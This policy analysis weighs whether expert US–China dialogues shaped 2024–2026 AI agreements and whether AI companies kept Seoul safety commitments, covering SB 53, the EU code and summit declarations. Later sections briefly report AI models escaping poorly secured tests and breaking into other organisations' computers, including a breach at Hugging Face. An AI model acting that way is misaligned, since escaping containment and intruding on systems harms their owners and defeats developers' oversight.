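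CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so Beijing did not have to choose between the groups that had competed for the role. Three of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, have collectively tested models for outputs ranging from insults to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. The members were also testing models before they joined, so the testing is not evidence of what CnAISDA added.

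Two months after the launch, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leaders' thinking. This is possible, but the wording is weak evidence for it, because Chinese officials use much the same terms when planning for epidemics and floods. The leaders also had a more pressing reason to study AI that spring, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model in January that shook financial markets worldwide.

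Seventeen companies in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, provide a better example of an idea being adopted there. They signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues describe the commitments as a domestic version of the pledges developers made at the Seoul summit. Here too the idea came from a summit rather than a private dialogue.

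Singer and colleagues named the World Artificial Intelligence Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. They wanted to see how seriously China's top leaders would treat frontier AI safety there and whether concrete commitments would follow. The Action Plan that Premier Li Qiang presented at the conference covered safety but was mostly about putting AI to use. We would need to know who drafted the part on safety before crediting CnAISDA with it.

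China may limit foreign downloads of its models, and those limits could offer a more demanding way to judge CnAISDA's influence. According to CnAISDA's launch document, countries should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. If Beijing restricted only the models that failed a test for help with biological weapons, and the regulator took that test from a CnAISDA member, the network would have affected a binding rule.

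### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Participants in Track II talks often mention the statement Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who joined the Thailand talks, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level.

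The policy was already in the United States' 2022 nuclear review, so the American government did not need the experts to suggest it. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official at the time and only later led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so at least one American brought knowledge of the policy from the government to the experts. The American government was already seeking this statement in May 2024, six months before it got it, when a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made.

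China changed its public position by making this promise, which the United States had already made. The Tsinghua team had reached a common understanding with Brookings on the subject by April 2024, and Fu Ying could easily have told former colleagues at the Foreign Ministry about it. The claim is therefore plausible, but nobody has described what she or anyone else on the team told officials, and American diplomats could have made the same case directly at the official talks in Geneva that May.

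The wording does not show which of these routes the idea took, because "human control" is the natural phrase for it and appeared in government papers long before the Lima meeting. The text alone would show the experts' influence only if the presidents had adopted something more peculiar to the dialogue, such as one of the definitions in its glossary.

Shanahan's "only" is therefore too strong, but expert talks may still have made the statement easier to agree on. A Tsinghua scholar could have told a Chinese official about the discussions, including that the Americans wanted a simple declaration and not a first step towards inspections. Although the proposal was American, this would have removed a reason to refuse it.

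Sarah Beran, a former diplomat who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR a more specific account of how governments use Track II. China had cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran said her side "floated some ideas" in Track II dialogues about how the talks could resume, at what level and on what topics. The Americans then took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in California in November 2023.

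Beran will soon become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues, so she has an interest in their reputation. But she was in government at the time, and she described steps that other participants could confirm or dispute. Her account is good evidence that officials use unofficial talks to test ideas, but not that experts supply those ideas, because these began with the government. The talks were also about military contacts in general, not AI.

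### Two governments' accounts of the 2026 meetings

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again in 2026, at three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi. After the first, in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about an agreement to hold talks on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed his remarks on 19 May, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the ministry called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to cooperate.

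The September meeting in Washington produced more detail. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of outcomes. The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
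|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders agreed to talks on AI | The leaders agreed to a dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
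| Shenzhen, November | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The September texts are so similar that officials must have worked on the wording together. The main difference is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but it does not appear in the Chinese list. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that two governments can describe even a carefully negotiated agreement in slightly different ways.

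The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control of AI but no agreement about the military.

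Xinhua's account doesn't mention the understanding, but it was published the day before Bessent's interview, so the omission is not a denial. The two leaders may have agreed in conversation and left the details to officials. But as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Taken literally, Bessent's version would be a very large commitment, because warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor may be too slow to approve each shot. Bessent probably meant something narrower, such as the decision to launch a major attack.

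Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while he was in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is consistent with the agreements with Xi, because a president can refuse rules written by an international body and still want a telephone line to the one other country with comparable technology.

### Official wording and earlier expert proposals

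Each of the main official statements resembles something that experts had proposed. Each also has a more ordinary source.

| Official statement | Similar expert proposal | More ordinary source |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi, 2024) | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams' common understanding of April 2024 | The US nuclear review of 2022 |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | National authorities for AI incidents, brought together by an international body (IDAIS, Venice, 2024) | Existing military hotlines |
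| AI always under human control (Xi, November 2026) | A ban on AI that improves itself without human approval (IDAIS, Beijing, 2024) | China's ethical norms of 2021 |
| Humans always involved in military decisions (Bessent, November 2026) | Human control of other strategic systems (Sun Chenghao, 2026) | Pentagon rules on human judgement in the use of force |

The closest match is Xi's call in Shenzhen to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which almost repeats the 2021 norms. Xue Lan is a known link between those norms and the government. If experts gave Xi this language, they probably did so through a Chinese advisory committee, but he may simply have been repeating what had been Chinese policy for five years. IDAIS first met in 2023, too late to be the origin of the phrase. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had started in 2019, but Singer and colleagues do not mention it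 in their account of the norms.

The incident channel is a better candidate for influence from abroad, because it was new in 2026. Experts had been working on the problem for years, and the Brookings–Tsinghua and Thailand groups had both worked through scenarios in which one country might mistake an accidental fault for an attack. But the September agreement set up a line between two governments, whereas IDAIS had asked for a network of national authorities under an international body. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, so an official who had never heard of IDAIS could easily have thought of a similar line for AI.

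Bessent is the best-known American official to have raised the idea of an incident channel in talks with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz does not say where Bessent got the idea, and writes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An agreement to have a channel contains too little detail to compare with Track II proposals. The case for influence would be much stronger if the two governments later adopted incident categories or a notification form that a Track II group had already drafted.

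Similarly, Sun proposed a list of strategic systems, while Bessent described a rule for all military decisions and mentioned no list. If officials start with Bessent's rule and need to define its scope, they may find Sun's suggestion useful. So far the two share only a general wish to keep humans involved in more than nuclear decisions.

Comparing only the proposals that resemble official texts also makes experts look more successful than they are. The registration rules and international audits that IDAIS proposed in 2024 are not among the eight outcomes that China listed in September 2026. The one proposal with a counterpart, on incidents, was among the least demanding. If a group makes twenty suggestions, governments will probably do one or two of them even if no official reads the group's statements.

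Experts sometimes follow the lead of governments as well. Xiao and colleagues open their 2026 collection with the leaders' agreement in May to begin a dialogue, and then discuss what that dialogue might cover. In June, after the leaders had met, the *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*. A Chinese scholar takes much less risk by writing about US–China cooperation on AI after such an article than before it. The number of expert papers from late 2026 that agree with official policy would therefore be weak evidence of who influenced whom.

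### Cyberattacks, accidents and trade

Track II talks alone cannot explain why the two governments started talking again in 2026. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running since 2019 and continued through the two years without official talks on AI, so something else must have changed in the spring of 2026.

The most likely cause is a sudden improvement in AI's ability to find weaknesses in software. Just before the May summit, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, which would explain why he was the one pressing China for a channel on AI incidents. Analysts had also mentioned autonomous weapons and AI-designed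 biological weapons before the summit, according to Malay Mail (2026).

Accidents may have added to the pressure. By July, tests of unreleased OpenAI models had led to the breach at Hugging Face, which gave officials preparing for the September summit a recent example of a system causing trouble outside the company that built it. The breach could help explain why the two sides added an incident channel in September, though it cannot explain their agreement in May to hold talks.

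Trade may have mattered too. At the September summit the governments also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to buy at least 20 million tonnes of American coal over two years. China's list of outcomes places the AI agreement between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. Leaders like to end a summit with a long list of results, and a dialogue on AI is easy to agree on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the meeting brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups. But nothing in the published outcomes shows that either side accepted the AI dialogue in return for a trade concession.

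Even if these explanations are right, experts could still have influenced what the governments discussed once they had decided to talk. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology who joined several Track II meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" there. Shanahan noticed that Chinese participants had become more willing to talk even though they thought their country was behind. An American official who heard this before September would have had reason to think Beijing might accept an incident channel, and could have pressed harder for it.

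Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue run by the Washington think tank CSIS, is similarly modest about what Track II talks can do. He said they give each side "a sort of road map" of the other's views and likely reactions. He thinks they can help prepare for official talks, but need support from both governments and cannot replace leadership. His account fits the events of 2026 better than Shanahan's claim about 2024, because the experts kept talking for two years and the governments acted only when they had their own reasons.

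The two governments have different worries, which limits what such a road map can achieve. NPR reported that American officials tend to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials think more about political stability and making their own chips. Experts can explain these priorities to each other, but they cannot offer China more chips or promise that Beijing will share details of a cyberattack. The Hong Kong conference had even less to offer, because it made no joint proposal and its only advantage was that it met a month before the May summit.

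### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be briefing papers that officials wrote before each agreement. A memo to Biden that cited the Brookings–Tsinghua understanding as a reason to think Xi would accept a nuclear statement would support Shanahan, while one that relied only on the 2022 policy and what Chinese diplomats had said in Geneva would count against him. The public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, but the government can withhold classified papers for longer.

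Chinese government documents would be even more valuable, because China's government is the one that changed its public position in 2024 and supported CnAISDA in 2025. A Foreign Ministry draft with a note from Fu Ying attached would be stronger evidence than interviews with Americans, but Beijing is unlikely to release such a document soon.

Interviews could provide answers sooner. A researcher could separately ask officials from both countries who first proposed the incident channel and when, and only then ask about expert dialogues. If an American and a Chinese official independently named the same Track II meeting, that would be strong evidence of its influence. Bessent could say whether anyone suggested the channel to him before the September talks. Former officials will probably write memoirs too, but they tend to remember their own ideas better than other people's.

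After each private dialogue, the organisers could give an archive a dated copy of every proposal, leaving out the names of the people who made it to comply with the Chatham House Rule. The copies would stay closed for ten years. Researchers could then compare the proposals with official texts and check which came first. The archive would also preserve the ideas that governments ignored, which participants have little reason to mention in interviews.

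## Do companies keep the commitments they sign at forums?

Companies' promises are easier to check than the influence of private talks, because some require companies to publish a document by a deadline. Developers of frontier AI made their most detailed joint promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Of the 20 organisations that eventually signed, 12 have published the safety plans they promised. But four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

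### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Britain last added names on 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit in Paris.

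The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's plan for dealing with severe risks from its models. In the text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a collection of AI policy documents, they also promised to:

- assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training
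- set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it
- explain how their safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or release a model at all if the safeguards could not do so

A company might decide, for example, that it could not tolerate a model that lets someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers. If users could easily get around the filters, the company would have to hold the model back.

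The text left the companies a lot of freedom. They chose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their governments, and could change their approach if they published their reasons. They could also withhold sensitive commercial information. The text assigned no one to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

### Where the idea came from

Some companies had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to *Published company policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks by the time of the summit. Google DeepMind released its framework only four days before the Seoul announcement, so the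 company may have had the summit in mind.

The Seoul summit's main contributions were a deadline and a larger group of companies. Nine more signatories published frameworks after Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in early February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit. EU officials and experts were then drafting a code of practice for AI developers, which gave companies another reason to write their plans down. But the code was not finished until July, so it doesn't explain why several companies published in the same week in February. The Seoul summit very probably affected when they published, and perhaps whether some published at all.

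### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed who had published what in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline.

| Position in March 2025 | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework first published before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Framework first published after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (draft) | 9 |
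| A related document, but no full framework | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it may have had no frontier model to write about. That would not excuse Mistral or Zhipu, which have both kept releasing new models.

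The other companies seem to have faced few consequences for missing the deadline, and they did not catch up. METR's totals were unchanged in December 2025. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, about three months later than promised. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

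### Three attempts to score the companies

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little, or ignore a good one. Three groups of researchers have tried to measure more than whether companies published frameworks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight earlier commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, on subjects such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

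This method measures disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it scored zero, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. That partly explains why companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would need the weights to copy the model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them barely develop models, and others may have had good reason not to describe their security to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues also could not tell which practices companies would have adopted without the commitments.

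In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work or have worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks that followed from Seoul. They used 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed what companies had written, so a high score does not prove that a company follows its plan. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have done much better without inventing anything new.

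The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, covers the widest range of practices. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The indicators cover the Seoul commitments as well as privacy, military work and whistleblower protection. Two of the graders, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, helped create IDAIS and CnAISDA. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban. The grades therefore reflect how responsible these experts consider a company to be, and only partly whether it keeps its commitments.

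| Assessment | What it covers | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies met their White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Average, 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Strength of 12 published frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D- | Mistral, F |

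Apple had signed only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. The six highest-scoring companies in their study all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises, but these companies are also among the largest AI developers, which have the most staff to write reports.

The main problem Stelling and colleagues found was vague language. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that says it may consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its commitment. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a company had kept to its framework.

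### The pledge to stop

Keeping a promise not to develop or release a dangerous model could cost a company far more than publishing a document. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel accused companies of "moving the goalposts". Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, changed its pledge in the third version of its policy, in February 2026.

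Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Their worry about losing customers is reasonable, but the Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead. It allows signatories to change their approach if they explain why, which partly justifies rewriting a framework. But a company that released a model above its own threshold because a rival had done so would break the plain meaning of what it signed.

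No company will pause AI development if each waits for the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support a pause, but, according to the Future of Life Institute, only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under rules everyone could verify. They have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow development. Evidently, many of the people who would have to keep the pledge doubt that companies can do so alone.

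### Late and missing safety reports

Companies had been accused of breaking a promise before they signed the Seoul commitments. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four big developers agreed to let governments test models before release. The following April, *Politico* reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's safety institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

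Later disputes have mostly concerned safety reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a first, short safety document on it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the March release as experimental and said it published such reports when a model became generally available. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

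Both defences rely on gaps in the Seoul text. Signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no date. It covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the company itself decides whether a new model qualifies. The critics still had a strong point about Google, because a safety report is meant to tell people about risks before they use a model, and the public was already using this one.

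### Chinese companies

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Zhipu's failure stands out because its chief executive had also signed the IDAIS call for red lines in March 2024. Five signatories from other countries had also failed to publish a full framework.

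Seventeen Chinese companies made similar promises at home by signing the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's commitments. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier risks. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, so a Chinese company may have more reason to keep these promises than ones it made to foreign governments.

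Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed plan, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings that a model is approaching them. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. These tests provide evidence about the models, but they don't show whether their developers follow any safety plan. The framework is also only a template, which developers don't have to use.

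The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to an independent check on the companies themselves, but it covers only three Chinese developers: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Its reviewers found no published framework at any of them. Alibaba and DeepSeek broke no Seoul commitment, since neither had signed, but outsiders have little evidence for judging how well they keep their Chinese commitments. The reviewers praised Z.ai for being more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey.

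Chinese companies could reply that they answer to regulators rather than the public. Under rules for generative AI that took effect in 2023, they must remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary and report the problem to the authorities. The institute gave its graders a guide to these rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure. The graders still described leaving extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity". The duties in the guide are mostly about content, and a company could meet all of them without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

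### When a promise becomes a duty

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, made part of the Seoul promise compulsory when it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
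| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company |
| Changing the framework | Give reasons publicly | Publish important changes and the reasons within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | No date | No later than the model's release |
| Model too dangerous to control | Do not develop or release it | No general duty to stop |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. A rival is about to launch a similar product, so the developer skips the test and releases its model early. Under the Seoul commitments, the worst it can expect is bad publicity, but under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue it for failing to follow its own framework.

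Now suppose Larkfield foresees the problem and deletes the sentence about biologists before the release. It has obeyed the law if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it had originally written that it "may consider" outside tests, it could have skipped them without changing the text. California therefore makes companies keep their promises but largely lets them decide how much to promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

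A fine of $1 million is small for these companies, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that the main duties cover. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. The law may matter more in lawsuits brought by others. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that lawyers in a case over the breach at Hugging Face have cited the law to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

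The European Union's code of practice comes closer to the promise to stop, because companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding and carries much larger fines. Companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish all of them. Mistral has signed the code, so European officials may have a Mistral framework that the public has never seen.

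These laws seem to have changed what companies write. As deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, five of the nine companies in the index published new or fuller frameworks, including xAI, which otherwise did badly. The reviewers still thought the frameworks lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

California's effort to require written safety plans began before the Seoul summit, so the summit should not be credited with the state's law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill requiring such plans in February 2024, three months before the companies signed. The governor vetoed that bill, and Wiener later wrote SB 53. The summit may have made his second attempt easier, because by then most of the companies concerned had published a framework and would have struggled to argue that the task was impossible.

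### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can adopt voluntary commitments long before a law takes effect. Anthropic published its first framework more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and regulators could learn from what it and other companies had tried. Wang and colleagues note that companies can experiment with ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and focus on reducing risk rather than avoiding lawsuits. A badly designed legal test could stay in force for years after engineers had found a better one.

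Voluntary commitments can also include companies that no single law covers. Companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates all signed the same text in Seoul. Once one company publishes a detailed safety measure, its competitors find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. Critics can also point to what a company promised, as the British parliamentarians did with Google.

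Companies sometimes withhold or delay models even when no law requires it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. These decisions probably cost both companies money, though companies also have a commercial interest in avoiding a disaster.

Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company look responsible even if the company has changed nothing. They recommend that companies state exactly what they will do and report on it, for example after six months. The record since Seoul supports this advice. Most signatories kept the promise that had a date and a visible result, while the open-ended promises were easier to weaken. But better drafting would not remove the pressure from competitors, the main reason companies give for retreating from the pledge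 to stop.

### The White House accord and the scientists' letter

President Trump chose another voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report. He signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to:

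- maintain "robust internal controls" over their models
- hire independent auditors to check whether the controls work
- have a committee of the company's board review the auditors' reports

Executives under commercial pressure are badly placed to check their own decisions, and these promises address that problem. On the day the companies signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who reported to the board might have made those concerns harder to ignore.

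Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it. He argued that companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the accord "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented it as only a start, and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

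The accord lacks enforcement, the same weakness its predecessors had. The companies already take some of its steps or had promised to, so even full compliance might change little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord would be easier to judge if the companies published the auditors' findings, but press accounts mention no requirement to do so.

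Two weeks later, 420 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They were responding to incidents in which AI models had escaped from badly secured tests and broken into other organisations' computers. They want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet at first. They also want an international body to set standards for containing such models and to record failures. They write that companies "must" report these failures to this body and that the reports should eventually become public.

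Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes the scientists as arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Their letter never mentions voluntary commitments or the White House accord, but the compulsory reporting to an outside body that it calls for clearly goes beyond them. The scientists do not explain who would punish a company that failed to report. An international body would need governments to give it that power, and the US government has rejected centralised international control of AI.

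Some people who accept that the incidents were serious disagree about the remedy. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. His view overlaps with the letter, whose signatories also say that standard security practices could have prevented the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with AI that acts against its developers' wishes. That may be true in Europe, but the act cannot require a developer to tell the American public about a failed test in California.

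Governments can also stop companies from keeping their promises. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American AI labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, the kind of access developers had agreed to at Bletchley.

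## Do shared norms hold when Washington and Beijing want different things?

Governments can abandon a declaration even more easily than companies can abandon a pledge, because no attorney general can sue a government for doing so. The United States and China have both endorsed two of the four declarations from the global AI summits, the first at Bletchley in 2023 and the latest at New Delhi in 2026. At Bletchley they accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk".

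### What governments endorsed at the four summits

| Summit and text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Only a "broad range of risks" |
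| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | "Severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Washington and Beijing can agree on alarming language about AI. Both endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and mentions "unintended issues of control". But governments resolved only to study the risks together and to build their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances".

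Ministers went further in Seoul, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described what a dangerous model might do and planned to work with companies and scientists to define the thresholds at which a risk would become severe, hoping to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text six months earlier, is not among the signatories listed for either Seoul statement. The reason is not public. The leaders' declaration came from the whole G7 plus four others, and its promise to promote "democratic values" would have been awkward for Beijing.

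The thresholds do not appear in the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories. Governments merely noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, and the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". More of the text covers access, jobs and energy use.

At Bletchley in 2023, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks of AI and of ways to address them. In New Delhi in 2026, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", according to the full text in Bhavsar (2026), *AI Impact Summit 2026*. Models had become far more capable in the meantime, so the much weaker wording can't reflect a smaller danger.

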